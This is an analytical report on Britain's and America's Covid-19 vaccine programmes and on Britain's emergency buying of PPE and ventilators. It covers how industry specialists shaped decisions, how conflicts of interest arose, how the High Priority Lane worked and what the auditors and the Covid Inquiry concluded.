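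ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell set up a joint venture, the Marine Well Containment Company, to keep capping and collection equipment ready for the Gulf. Smaller operators could share the equipment, so they would not each need resources on BP's scale. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar proposed an Ocean Energy Safety Institute to train more specialists and bring together experts from agencies, universities and industry. BP's criminal sentence also required the company to pay $350 million for research, training and better ways to prevent and respond to spills in the Gulf.

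## Covid-19 vaccine programmes in the United States and Britain

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, the American and British governments brought people from the drug industry into government almost from the start, to choose and buy vaccines. During the Gulf oil spill, by contrast, government scientists had needed weeks to gain real influence over BP's engineers. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, began on 15 May, with Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), as its chief adviser. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began in April, and Kate Bingham, managing partner of the biotechnology investment firm SV Health Investors, became its chair in May.

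The United States and Britain were both vaccinating people against Covid-19 before the end of 2020. New vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop, and nobody had previously developed a successful one against a human coronavirus.

### Who made the decisions

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. Slaoui led the scientific work, and General Gustave Perna, who had run the US Army's supply command, was chief operating officer. Both reported to the secretaries of the two departments. The Defense Department awarded contracts on the health department's behalf, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine factories. Officials also asked for 16 defence staff to work in quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own. By the end of 2020 the departments had committed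 about $13 billion, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

Britain put its Vaccine Taskforce in the business department. In her evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*, Bingham (2025) recalls that the Taskforce's first officials knew little about the drug industry. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, therefore gave them a board of outside experts, which Bingham joined in April 2020. When the government asked her to chair the Taskforce, she requested a direct line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget and a six-month term. She was unpaid. The business secretary, Alok Sharma, answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's work and spending.

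A vaccine purchase went through five steps:

1. A team of industry experts under Bingham's deputy, Clive Dix, reviewed the data and recommended a vaccine.
2. The Taskforce outlined a deal with the company, and a government negotiator, Maddy McTernan, worked out the legal terms.
3. Nick Elliott, the Taskforce's director general, prepared a business case, often more than 100 pages long.
4. The most senior official in the business department approved it.
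5. Four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, made the final decision.

The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) explains that ministers had to approve every vaccine deal and any manufacturing project above £70 million. Bingham thought this worked well but was surprised that the standard business case had no section on science.

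The government could also reject the Taskforce's choices. In June 2020 the Taskforce provisionally agreed to buy a million doses of an AstraZeneca antibody treatment, meant for about 500,000 people whose immune systems might not respond to a vaccine. The health department later decided it did not want any. Bingham believes this may have led to deaths, and four years later she still did not know who had made the decision.

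The Taskforce estimated in June 2020 that it would need about £5 billion. Much of this estimate was guesswork, as was the civil servants' calculation that successful vaccines would be worth between £10 billion and £200 billion to the economy. The government's review dates the approval of a £5.2 billion budget to July, while Bingham says the Treasury endorsed it only in September. The delay did little harm, because the team could negotiate without formal consent, which it needed only for binding contracts.

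### Industry specialists in the Taskforce

Before Bingham arrived, officials had asked a management consultancy to survey the world's vaccines and recommend which to buy. The firm had no specialist knowledge of vaccines. Bingham gave the work instead to Dix, a biotechnology executive whose companies she had backed before. Relying on the consultancy would have left officials unable to judge the vaccines or the firm's advice.

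The Taskforce's steering group had 11 members, including a specialist in drug manufacturing, the head of the Bioindustry Association (a trade body), a former diplomat, the deputy chief medical officer and managers who had worked at the Ministry of Defence. More than 150 people worked for the Taskforce by the time Bingham left in December 2020, most of them supporting these leaders. Some manufacturing experts came on secondment. Pfizer also placed its own staff in the team, which helped with planning deliveries but meant that a supplier's employees were working within its customer's organisation.

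### Choosing the vaccines

Dix's team started with about 190 vaccines and cut the list to 30, then 23, then 15. They dropped any that could not enter clinical trials in 2020. For the rest, they asked whether the vaccine was likely to be safe, work and win approval, and whether the company could make it quickly on a large scale. Price was not a deciding factor. They first thought they would need up to 12 vaccines, but settled on seven.

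Operation Warp Speed had similar criteria. It wanted good early data, large trials starting between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. It chose six vaccines, two from each of three technologies:

- Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise.
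- Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus.
- Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself, with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

When the British team began work, regulators had approved many protein vaccines but no mRNA or adenovirus-vector vaccine for any disease.

The table gives Britain's original orders and what became of them by September 2022, using figures from the government's review.

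| Vaccine | Technology | Original order (million doses) | British approval | What happened to the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 100 | December 2020 | About half used, half donated |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | 40 | December 2020 | Raised to 189 million |
| Moderna | mRNA | 17 | January 2021 | Raised to 77 million |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 | May 2021 | Cut to 20 million, all donated |
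| Novavax | Protein | 60 | February 2022 | Cut to between 1 million and 16 million |
| Valneva | Whole inactivated virus | 60 | April 2022 | Cancelled in September 2021 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | 60 | December 2022 | Cut to 7.5 million |

The Americans chose the same vaccines, except for Valneva's. The two teams may simply have read the evidence the same way, but they also came from a small industry whose senior people knew one another. Vallance, like Slaoui, had been an executive at GSK, and Bingham spoke to Slaoui about at least one of the companies.

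Officials had expected to back a vaccine from Imperial College London, but the experts on Bingham's team doubted that it would work well enough or that anyone could manufacture it at scale. They tried to find Imperial a commercial partner and, when that failed, rejected the vaccine.

### Why it pays to back several vaccines

The Taskforce's business case gave each vaccine a chance of between 5 and 10 per cent of proving safe and effective. If *p* is that chance and the vaccines succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* vaccines works is:

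1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each vaccine has a 10 per cent chance of success (*p* = 0.1), the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. At the pessimistic figure of 5 per cent each, it is about 30 per cent.

Each extra vaccine adds less to the chance of having one that works than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. If each has a 10% chance of working, the seventh adds 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or about 5.3 percentage points. If a working vaccine was worth £10 billion, the lowest of the civil servants' estimates, that added chance was worth about £530 million. Britain had agreed to pay £914 million upfront in the five contracts it had signed by 8 December 2020, an average of about £183 million each. Buying a seventh vaccine therefore made sense even on cautious assumptions, as long as most of the remaining price was due only if the vaccine worked.

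The calculation is too optimistic if the vaccines might all fail for the same reason. Suppose there was an even chance that the spike protein was a good target, and that each vaccine had a 20 per cent chance of working if it was and no chance if it wasn't. Each vaccine would still have a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one of seven worked would be ½ × (1 − 0.8⁷), or about 40 per cent, and buying more could never raise it above 50 per cent. Buying vaccines that use different technologies reduces this problem, but six of Britain's seven still relied on the spike protein. The exception was Valneva's, which the Taskforce added partly because it used the whole virus.

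British regulators eventually approved all seven vaccines the Taskforce chose. If each had really had an independent 10 per cent chance, the odds against that would have been ten million to one. The experts were probably too pessimistic, and the vaccines' prospects must have been linked, since the spike protein turned out to be an excellent target. Bingham counts the approvals as proof that her team chose well, but they are weaker evidence than that, because several vaccines the Taskforce did not choose, including two from the Chinese companies Sinopharm and Sinovac, also went into wide use abroad.

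### Buying before proof

To limit its losses if a vaccine fails, a vaccine company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and builds most of its manufacturing capacity only when success looks likely. In 2020 governments took over much of the risk of loss so that companies could run trials and start production at the same time. GAO found that the companies generally followed the usual development steps but overlapped them, and that all of them gathered early safety data on small groups before starting large trials.

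The Taskforce negotiated each deal separately:

- AstraZeneca agreed to work without profit, and Britain reimbursed its costs as they arose. Britain would not get this money back if the vaccine failed.
- Pfizer wanted little government help. Britain committed more than $800 million for 40 million doses, the most the company could guarantee.
- Valneva received a small payment upfront and more as it met targets. Britain also paid to upgrade its Scottish factory, in return for royalties on exports.
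- Moderna wanted full payment at once, with no refund if its vaccine failed. The Taskforce doubted that doses would arrive soon and at first ordered only 7 million.

In the United States, about $8.8 billion of the $13 billion went through "other transaction agreements". Most federal procurement rules do not apply to these agreements, so officials and companies can negotiate terms for each project. Some of the agreements were made through Advanced Technology International, a private company that manages a consortium of defence medical suppliers. This flexibility saved time, but officials had to negotiate protections that an ordinary contract would contain automatically, such as the government's rights to inventions it had paid for.

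Every company that negotiated with Britain asked for unlimited protection against claims for injury or death. American law gave them broad immunity. Britain refused to pass a similar law but agreed to cover the companies' losses from such claims. In July 2020, the Taskforce heard from Pfizer that the Trump administration planned to requisition all of Pfizer's available vaccine, and that Britain could secure its place only by agreeing to the terms, including this protection, within 24 hours. Officials had already estimated the possible liabilities, and they met the deadline.

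The power the Trump administration planned to use came from the Defense Production Act, which also lets federal agencies move their orders to the front of a supplier's queue. By December 2020 officials had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. At one factory, materials that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks, so priority was valuable. The ratings also made American suppliers riskier for other buyers. Bingham was somewhat reassured that BioNTech, the German company that held the rights to the Pfizer vaccine, would supply Britain from Belgium.

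### Making the doses in Britain

Officials knew from the start that Britain could not make enough vaccine. This was stated in the title of a slide dated 16 April 2020, which was prepared for the head of the civil service and shown at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The government had decided in 2018 to pay for a Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire, but it had not yet been built.

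Ian McCubbin, the Taskforce's manufacturing specialist, suggested putting the equipment planned for the new centre, and the staff it had already recruited, into an existing Oxford Biomedica factory. The factory later made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. McCubbin also reserved all the vial-filling capacity that Wockhardt, a company in Wales, could offer, before anyone knew which vaccine would go into the vials. Wockhardt filled vials for more than 87 million doses.

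These decisions may be the best evidence for putting specialists inside government. McCubbin knew which factories existed and what they could do, whereas buyers of protective equipment, some of whom used a priority lane for recommended suppliers, mostly had to judge the offers they received.

### Doses, costs and lives

On 8 December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to start vaccinating against Covid-19, and the United States followed six days later. Trials had shown that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were each about 95 per cent effective.

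Both programmes overestimated early vaccine supply. Britain's first agreement with AstraZeneca envisaged 30 million doses in September 2020, but by June the company's low yields had made that estimate unrealistic. In the United States, Operation Warp Speed had set a goal of 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January. Supply then grew quickly, and Americans had received 147.8 million doses by 27 March. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) put the cost at $20 billion or more by mid-March, mostly for awards to the six vaccine companies. By April the US government had bought 1.2 billion doses, far more than the country needed.

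In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that the contracts signed by then would cost £2.9 billion for 267 million doses, or about £11 each. The office's later report, *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022), put total funding up to March 2022 at £8.3 billion, including £4.6 billion for the Vaccine Taskforce. Only 4 per cent of doses in England had been wasted by October 2021.

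One study cited by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that vaccines had saved about 475,000 lives in England and Scotland by March 2023. The Taskforce deserves only part of the credit, because vaccines would have reached Britain eventually without it, and the government agreed the outline of its largest order, from AstraZeneca, in April 2020, before Bingham took over. Her team's clearest contributions were probably the early Pfizer order and the work on manufacturing.

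### What the auditors and the Inquiry concluded

GAO mainly criticised the American programme for what happened after companies had made the vaccine. State officials often did not know how many doses they would receive or when, which made it hard to plan appointments. In September 2020 GAO had recommended that the health department set a timetable for a national distribution plan. In April 2021 it was still urging the government to coordinate better and manage public expectations.

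Bingham objected strongly to the National Audit Office's decision to start an investigation in July 2020, and the auditors delayed it by a month. In January 2021 she wrote to the head of the office that the audit had distracted her team at a crucial time and that the auditors lacked the skills to offer new insights. She would have preferred them to start in November or later. Her complaint about timing is reasonable, since the team was still choosing vaccines. But the audit gave Parliament independent figures on the contracts within months, whereas Congress waited until 2011 for GAO's full account of the New York Fed's contracts from 2008.

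In the summer of 2020, Bingham asked Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, to review the Taskforce because she expected attacks from elsewhere in government. He praised it highly. He was well qualified, but Bingham had chosen him, and he later became the Taskforce's chair. That November, a separate review by a government body that checks major projects also credited the team's expertise and speed.

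The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on vaccines and treatments on 16 April 2026. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs it, called vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she credited the Taskforce, decades of earlier research, the decision to pay for vaccines before anyone knew they would work, and a regulator that reviewed data as companies produced it. She wants future governments to set up specialist taskforces quickly and to pay for a wide range of vaccines before knowing whether they will work.

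Hallett was more critical of how Britain treated the small number of people whom vaccines harmed. The government had protected the companies from losses but left injured people with some of the cost. They could claim a single payment of £120,000, but only if they were at least 60 per cent disabled. According to The Independent's *Covid inquiry* (2026), 125 applications between 2021 and 2023 led to payment and 2,266 were refused. Hallett wants the government to raise the maximum payment and introduce smaller ones for less serious injuries.

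### Slaoui's shares

Slaoui was a director of Moderna and owned shares in both Moderna and GSK, two of the companies that Operation Warp Speed supported. When he took the job, he left Moderna's board and sold his Moderna holdings. He kept his GSK shares, which he described as his retirement savings, and promised to give any increase in their value to medical research.

He could keep the shares because the government hired him as a contractor, for a fee of $1, not as an employee. The conflict-of-interest law under which a New York Fed official needed a waiver in 2008 covers employees but not contractors. Critics in Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, argued that his contractor status was a way around the law, and that he should sell the shares or leave.

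Slaoui's promise reduced what he could gain, but the public had to trust him to keep it, and it did not address any loyalty to his old company. There is little sign that the shares affected the results. Of the six vaccines, only Sanofi–GSK's had not reached large-scale trials by January 2021, and Britain ordered it too. The US government could still have avoided the dispute by hiring Slaoui as an employee and publishing a waiver, which would have made an official responsible for the exception.

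Bingham's account also shows the value of checking an adviser's opinion. When she asked Slaoui about Moderna, he was convinced it could increase production but less sure when doses would reach other countries. Dix's team had found Moderna reluctant to answer detailed questions about its factories and expected no large deliveries to Britain before mid-2021. Bingham followed her own team's advice. Moderna did increase production, as Slaoui had expected, but it made no large deliveries to Britain before mid-2021.

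### Bingham's role at her investment firm

Bingham remained managing partner of SV Health Investors while she ran the Taskforce, and still held that post at the firm when she gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The government had appointed her without an open competition. She had been at university with the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister, though he did not sit on the panel that approved vaccine deals.

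By her account, the safeguards were extensive. Officials examined her activities before her appointment, and the Cabinet Office signed off the result. She declared her interests, kept the declaration up to date and left two outside boards. SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was in the job. It also barred a stock-market fund it managed from trading vaccine shares until a year after she left, at some risk to that fund's investors.

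These measures dealt well with the danger that SV would profit from inside information, but did less about its relationships with the companies Bingham was assessing. Pfizer, GSK and Johnson & Johnson, which owns Janssen, had all invested in a dementia fund that SV managed. SV had also sold companies to Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, and might hope to do so again. These relationships were a conflict of interest, even if they never influenced her.

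Bingham would answer that the Taskforce needed people with these relationships. In May 2020 she could contact a senior executive at BioNTech directly because she had once backed him in another company. Two months later Britain became the first country to sign outline terms for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. Although ministers made the final decisions, they had little scientific knowledge, so publishing her firm's links to each supplier would have been a useful extra check.

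Newspapers also criticised the Taskforce for hiring public relations consultants. Bingham said that she had never worked with the firm before and that civil servants had handled the contract. She blamed much of the hostile coverage on briefings from the prime minister's office and the health department.

### What Britain lost when the team broke up

Dix took over from Bingham in December 2020. According to Bingham, he never received a formal letter of appointment or the cooperation she had been given, and he resigned. Officials then removed other industry experts. The Taskforce came partly under the health department in August 2021 and closed in September 2022. The UK Health Security Agency took over buying vaccines as a permanent function, and another government office took over manufacturing work. The government later used the Taskforce as a model for its AI taskforce, and Bingham complained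 that many projects used the Vaccine Taskforce's name without its methods.

Bingham thinks that officials stopped treating companies as partners and began treating them as adversaries. Her main example is Valneva. Britain cancelled its order weeks before trial results that she says showed the vaccine was safe and highly effective, and more than 100 people lost their jobs. The contract let the government withdraw if it paid the costs so far, but it tried to avoid paying them by accusing Valneva of breaking the contract. The government's review lists the cancellation among its efforts to avoid buying doses it did not need, which may explain why it ended the order but not why it tried to avoid those costs.

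She also criticises the decision to rely on mRNA vaccines when Britain had paid for other kinds that might give broader protection. The government had better reasons for this than she acknowledges, because it had paid for a trial that compared seven vaccines as boosters, and the results helped to persuade its scientific advisers to recommend mRNA. She is also not quite right that Britain never used the protein vaccines, since doctors could give Novavax's in exceptional cases from September 2022. Her stronger point is that the mRNA approach might not work in the next pandemic.

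The board of the unfinished vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire sold it in April 2022 to Catalent, an American company that planned to invest about £120 million. Catalent paused the work that November, and Bingham knew of no guarantee that Britain could use the site in an emergency. The government spent £127.3 million on a plant in Essex that it never needed for Covid-19 vaccines and that is now used for cell and gene therapies. It did not pursue the Taskforce's plan for a large antibody factory, although several companies had shown interest.

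### Vaccine capacity in 2026

Britain has more vaccine manufacturing capacity than it had in early 2020. Moderna has built an mRNA centre at Harwell in Oxfordshire under a partnership announced in 2022, and Darlington has a smaller public mRNA facility. But this capacity depends heavily on mRNA technology, and a single company owns the largest site. On the day the Inquiry's report came out, a government statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026) listed manufacturing among the areas that needed more work.

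Hallett warned that Britain must not let its capability "wither". She recommended a panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and treatments. Bingham would go further and have a permanent pandemic security chief from the private sector, with a budget and direct access to the prime minister. She thinks a competent government would not need emergency taskforces. A panel would be cheaper and easier to keep free of conflicts of interest, but it might have little power to stop a department from selling a factory or cancelling a contract.

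The United States dropped the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, and Slaoui left. The two departments kept working together until the end of that year, when the health department took over. Pfizer and Moderna still have large factories, so the country can still make mRNA vaccines, but government support for developing new ones has fallen sharply. In August 2025 the health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, although the first two vaccines Operation Warp Speed delivered were of this type.

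## Britain's emergency buying of Covid-19 equipment

Specialists chose the suppliers for Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, but the officials who bought masks, gowns and gloves in the spring of 2020 mostly had to learn the job while doing it. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, which covers the buying of medical equipment, Hallett (2026) concluded that they eventually obtained it on the scale needed, but at huge cost. The UK government and the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment (PPE) and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

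### The stockpile and the plans

Britain had kept a stockpile of PPE since the 2009 flu pandemic. Planners had designed it to last 15 weeks in another flu pandemic and to protect hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. It did not cover care homes, and Covid-19 could spread from people without symptoms. Much of the stock was missing or out of date. England held 3.8 million masks in January 2020, but officials expected only 34 per cent to be usable by April. In June 2019, government advisers had recommended buying 20 million gowns, and the buying began in February 2020.

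Health officials had also relied on standby contracts, under which suppliers would deliver more PPE when a pandemic began. The government's supply company for the health service in England activated these on 31 January. The suppliers could not deliver, because governments everywhere were trying to buy from the same factories, most of them in China, and nobody had prepared a backup plan. A large exercise in 2016 had rehearsed a flu pandemic but had not tested whether PPE would keep arriving. By 19 March, Cabinet Office analysts expected England to use up its aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks.

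That month the health department set up a new buying operation, the PPE Cell, with officials from across government and logistics experts from the Army. Andy Wood, who led its buyers, told the Inquiry that he had no expertise in PPE. Separate teams bought from China, from British manufacturers and from new suppliers, and the China and new-supplier teams sometimes bid against each other. Export prices for some types of Chinese PPE rose by as much as 1,252 per cent.

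### From public appeal to contract

On 23 March, Cabinet Office officials warned the health department not to appeal to the public for PPE until it had a proper system for sorting the replies. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, decided to go ahead. An online form opened on 30 March and drew about 3,000 offers in its first week. Hancock made the public appeal on 10 April. Over about 15 weeks, some 15,000 suppliers made 25,000 offers.

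An offer had to pass through eight stages, each with its own team, and could not start one stage until it had finished the one before. The main steps were:

1. Officials sorted the offers and set aside those that did not look credible.
2. Technical specialists compared the supplier's certificates and test results with the government's specification.
3. A "closing" team negotiated the terms. Most checks on the company's finances and reliability also happened at this point.
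4. One of three senior officials approved the spending. The Treasury's condition was that buyers make reasonable attempts to pay no more than 25 per cent above the recent average price.
5. The department signed the contract. Ministers did not make award decisions.

The technical checks were difficult even for experts. Masks that protected the wearer counted as PPE and those that protected the patient as medical devices, and each category had its own regulator. One regulator wrote an eight-page paper on whether aprons were PPE. Officials and regulators decided in May 2020 that aprons were medical devices, then in August that they were PPE. Forged safety certificates could also look convincing. In April, senior officials asked the buyers to take slightly more risk on these checks to avoid losing good offers, which left more to inspect after delivery.

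Even a good offer could take weeks to process, but the market moved so fast that officials generally considered an offer more than two weeks old no longer credible. On one day in May, they were assessing more than 6,000 offers and awarding contracts on three.

Hancock still believes the appeal was right because he thinks any extra offer was worth having. Gareth Rhys Williams, then the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that it had produced very little compared with meeting with the industry. Scotland's experience supports his view. After a similar appeal, its health service received so many offers that its mailboxes ran out of space, but only one offer led to a contract.

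### How the High Priority Lane arose

Suppliers with contacts in government bypassed the queue by writing to ministers, MPs and senior officials, who passed the offers on and often asked later about their progress. In March 2020 Emily Lawson, an NHS England director working on PPE, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox so that officials could deal with them first and keep the people who referred them informed. This became the High Priority Lane, also known as the VIP Lane, which ran until May. Officials saw it partly as a way to stop the referrals from disrupting everyone else's work.

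The government did not advertise the lane, and at first only senior officials, ministers and their special advisers knew about it. Referrals also came from opposition MPs, healthcare leaders and trade union officials, some of whom did not know a separate route existed. Rachel Reeves, then a Labour shadow minister, passed on about 20 suppliers, and officials rejected them all. Of the 36 people whose referrals led to contracts, 15 had a connection with the governing Conservative Party and none with any other party. Hallett did not think anyone had intended this. Most referrals came through ministers' offices, and people who knew a minister were more likely to know a Conservative.

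Offers in the lane faced easier criteria at the sorting stage, because officials assumed that a supplier recommended by a senior person was credible. But nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave evidence on the point had not checked the suppliers themselves. Companies in the lane could expect first contact within about a day, and they had their own caseworker and feedback that helped them improve their offers. They then faced the same technical and financial checks as everyone else, though often sooner. Since other offers could go out of date while they waited, starting early was a large advantage. Some of the most experienced buyers also worked on the lane, which slowed the ordinary queue.

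The case of Meller Designs, a fashion company, shows how a connection could help. Its owner, David Meller, was a friend of the Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove and had given £3,250 to Gove's 2016 campaign to lead the Conservative Party. Gove's office forwarded Meller's emails to officials. When Meller said he was still waiting for a reply, Gove asked his staff to make sure that officials were considering the offers. Officials noted the friendship in their documents, and the company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove told the Inquiry that he had no influence over the awards, but an unknown supplier that got no reply had nobody to chase officials for it.

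### Whether the lane found better suppliers

Several officials who worked in the PPE Cell said that offers in the lane were larger and more credible than the rest. They were right about the size, as lane contracts averaged about £36 million and other contracts about £17 million. The table compares the two groups using health department data from the report. The percentages in the last row, and the number and value of contracts outside the lane, are calculated from the report's totals.

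| | High Priority Lane | Outside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that made offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (13 per cent) | 160 (1 per cent) |
| Contracts awarded | 117 | 257 |
| Total value | £4.2 billion | £4.4 billion |
| Contracts placed directly with manufacturers | 13 (11 per cent) | 73 (28 per cent) |
| Average unit price | Higher for each type of PPE | Lower |
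| Contracts with performance problems | Larger share | Smaller share |
| Contracts with a quality problem after final checks | 21 (18 per cent) | 19 (7 per cent) |

A supplier in the lane was about 12 times as likely to win a contract as one outside it. (The report's figure of 13 seems to come from the rounded percentages.) This gap doesn't prove the process was unfair, because better offers should win more often. But the lane's contracts went worse than the others, which suggests its offers were not better.

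The price comparison is the weakest part of this evidence. It covers only 262 contracts for single types of PPE and does not account for differences in specification or delivery speed. The lane also closed in May, so its contracts were signed when buyers were most desperate. The data on manufacturers have gaps too, especially outside the lane. The quality figures are stronger evidence, although haste early in the crisis may explain some of the difference. At the least, they do not support the idea that a senior person's recommendation was a good sign of quality.

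Many suppliers in the special lane were intermediaries who knew which factories had stock. The health department lacked that knowledge and had to pay for it. Intermediaries were sometimes the only quick way to get PPE, but officials didn't need a special lane to use them. Northern Ireland put all offers through the same process, whoever had sent them, and its buyers reported no difficulty with the volume. An expert witness found nothing like the lane in any other country. In 2022 the High Court ruled the lane unlawful because it had not treated offers equally.

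### Favourable treatment, but no finding of corruption

Hallett found that some suppliers had received favourable treatment, but she found no evidence of corruption or cronyism by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award or reject contracts. The advantage came earlier, when officials decided which offers to look at first, and a fair final decision could not help a supplier whose offer never reached that stage.

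The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's published findings leave out one company, PPE Medpro. According to the Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026), a legal order keeps the chapter on the company secret to avoid undermining criminal investigations. The Inquiry will publish the chapter when the order ends. Until then, nobody outside the Inquiry can judge how that evidence fits with the general finding.

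The department's checks for conflicts of interest were too narrow for an operation that drew on the whole of government. Its form for new suppliers covered only links to the health department and its agencies. Ayanda Capital accurately declared no conflict before it won a £252.5 million contract for masks. But one of its senior advisers had sat on a government trade advisory body, and an official at the trade department had vouched for him. Hallett concluded that the buyers should have identified and dealt with the risk.

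The public could not easily spot such links either. The department awarded all its PPE contracts without competition, and it missed the 30-day deadline for publishing notices for 94 per cent of the contracts awarded by early October 2020. Officials had put buying ahead of publishing, and collecting the details by hand was slow. Those were reasonable excuses in April but had become poor ones by September.

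### How almost £10 billion went to waste

Faulty goods account for only part of the waste. The health department classed 3.86 billion items as unfit to pass on to health and care workers and estimated that £2.6 billion was at risk, about a quarter of the total waste. It put losses from fraud at £256 million. The Inquiry also blames overbuying, so the total apparently includes usable equipment that nobody needed. It probably also includes losses from falling prices, since stock bought at the peak in early 2020 was worth much less once the market had settled.

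The government bought too much PPE partly because it did not know what it already had. Most hospitals had no electronic record of how fast they used PPE, so analysts had to estimate it, and they erred on the side of caution. Officials often failed to record delivery dates when they placed orders, and until May the PPE Cell could not track when its purchases would reach Britain. Meanwhile, each buying team was trying to get as much as it could. By June, the government was on course to buy far more than it needed.

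In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, Hallett said ministers had been right to risk public money, because delay would have put health workers in unacceptable danger. Some of the surplus was therefore insurance, like the flu vaccine that governments ordered in 2009 and did not use. But officials also couldn't tell how much equipment was already on its way, and the decision to buy extra doesn't explain why.

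The Treasury had little chance to stop the spending. In March 2020 it approved one $20 million purchase despite "deep discomfort" about the checks, because it had heard that only two weeks of stock remained. It later refused to approve £13 billion of PPE spending retrospectively, so the department had to record it as irregular in its accounts. The department had recovered about £63 million of its fraud losses by December 2024. A year later, a commissioner appointed by the Treasury to pursue Covid fraud agreed that the department should drop claims worth £762 million against PPE suppliers, because they were unlikely to succeed.

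### The ventilator programme

Ventilators were in even shorter supply at first. In March 2020, officials thought British hospitals had access to 6,000 to 8,000, while models suggested patients might need 59,000 to 138,000 ventilator beds. The government tried to buy more abroad and asked British industry to make them through a programme called the Ventilator Challenge.

The ventilator programme began with a specification that Ramani Moonesinghe, a senior NHS England doctor, and her husband, an experienced engineer, wrote in one working day on 13 March. Manufacturers worked to this document, and officials revised it as doctors learned more about the disease. A panel that included doctors, the medical devices regulator and an independent tester advised ministers on each design. The regulator worked alongside the engineers, who could therefore correct problems during development.

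Officials also matched small ventilator makers with large companies that knew how to mass-produce. Penlon, for example, worked with Ford, McLaren, Siemens and Airbus, and had a production contract within two weeks. By July the programme had delivered more than 15,000 ventilators, which would normally have taken about four and a half years. The programme missed its original target of 30,000 by the end of April, but hospitals needed far fewer than the models had predicted.

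The specification and the tests also helped officials resist pressure from ministers. Johnson and Gove both encouraged officials to help secure a purchase from Dyson, the household appliance maker. Experts judged its ventilator less suitable for patients than others, and Dyson got no contract. In the High Priority Lane, by contrast, officials let the referrer's status affect how they handled an offer.

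Buying ready-made machines abroad was riskier because Moonesinghe's team often had only the makers' marketing material to judge them by. The first model officials bought was a Chinese ventilator meant mainly for transporting patients, and one hospital doctor warned that using it in intensive care could kill people. The government withdrew it in April and got back 70 per cent of the price, losing about £1.2 million.

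The Ventilator Challenge's open appeal brought in about 5,300 offers, and Rhys Williams said that sorting them "nearly broke the back of the team". Smiths Medical, an established ventilator maker, objected to the liability it would carry when companies new to medical equipment built its machines, and the negotiations delayed its partners. The government wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it did not use. John Manners-Bell, a supply chain expert, told the Inquiry that the large manufacturers might have done more good by finding scarce parts for existing ventilator makers. That might have been cheaper, but in March nobody knew which approach would work, and the programme increased production of existing designs as well as trying new ones.

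The ventilator programme was much smaller than PPE buying, with total spending of about £700 million, so the two are not directly comparable. But the PPE buyers later used some of the same methods successfully. Paul Deighton, whom the government brought in during April to lead PPE buying, had his staff seek out British manufacturers that could produce in volume. He gave each type of product its own team, which guided companies through all eight stages. About 29 per cent of these contracts had performance problems, compared with 56 per cent of those placed by the team buying from China. The rest of the PPE Cell switched to product teams in July, after the worst shortages had passed.

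### Consultants in buying and in NHS Test and Trace

By late June 2020 the PPE Cell had 611 officials, 34 consultants and 148 other outside advisers. Firms such as McKinsey and Efficio modelled how much equipment the country needed, and Deloitte helped look for suppliers. Hallett thought outside advisers had made important contributions, because the civil service had too few people skilled in data analysis, logistics and project management. But the modellers could do little about missing hospital records, and their estimates of how much PPE was needed were much too high.

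Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, had strong scientists but few contacts with companies that made tests, and no large buying operation. In mid-March the country could carry out 2,000 to 3,000 tests a day, but ministers wanted 100,000. The health department took over and built a new organisation, which became NHS Test and Trace in May and cost more than £25 billion. Beverley Jandziol, a commercial specialist from the Cabinet Office, led the buying with a growing team, supported by outside advisers.

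Hallett found that the government had not planned properly for using such advisers. Much of her evidence came from Jandziol's account of the testing programme. There were too few experienced officials to supervise the advisers or explain how the civil service worked, and it was often unclear who had authority over what. Advisers also came and went quickly, taking their knowledge with them.

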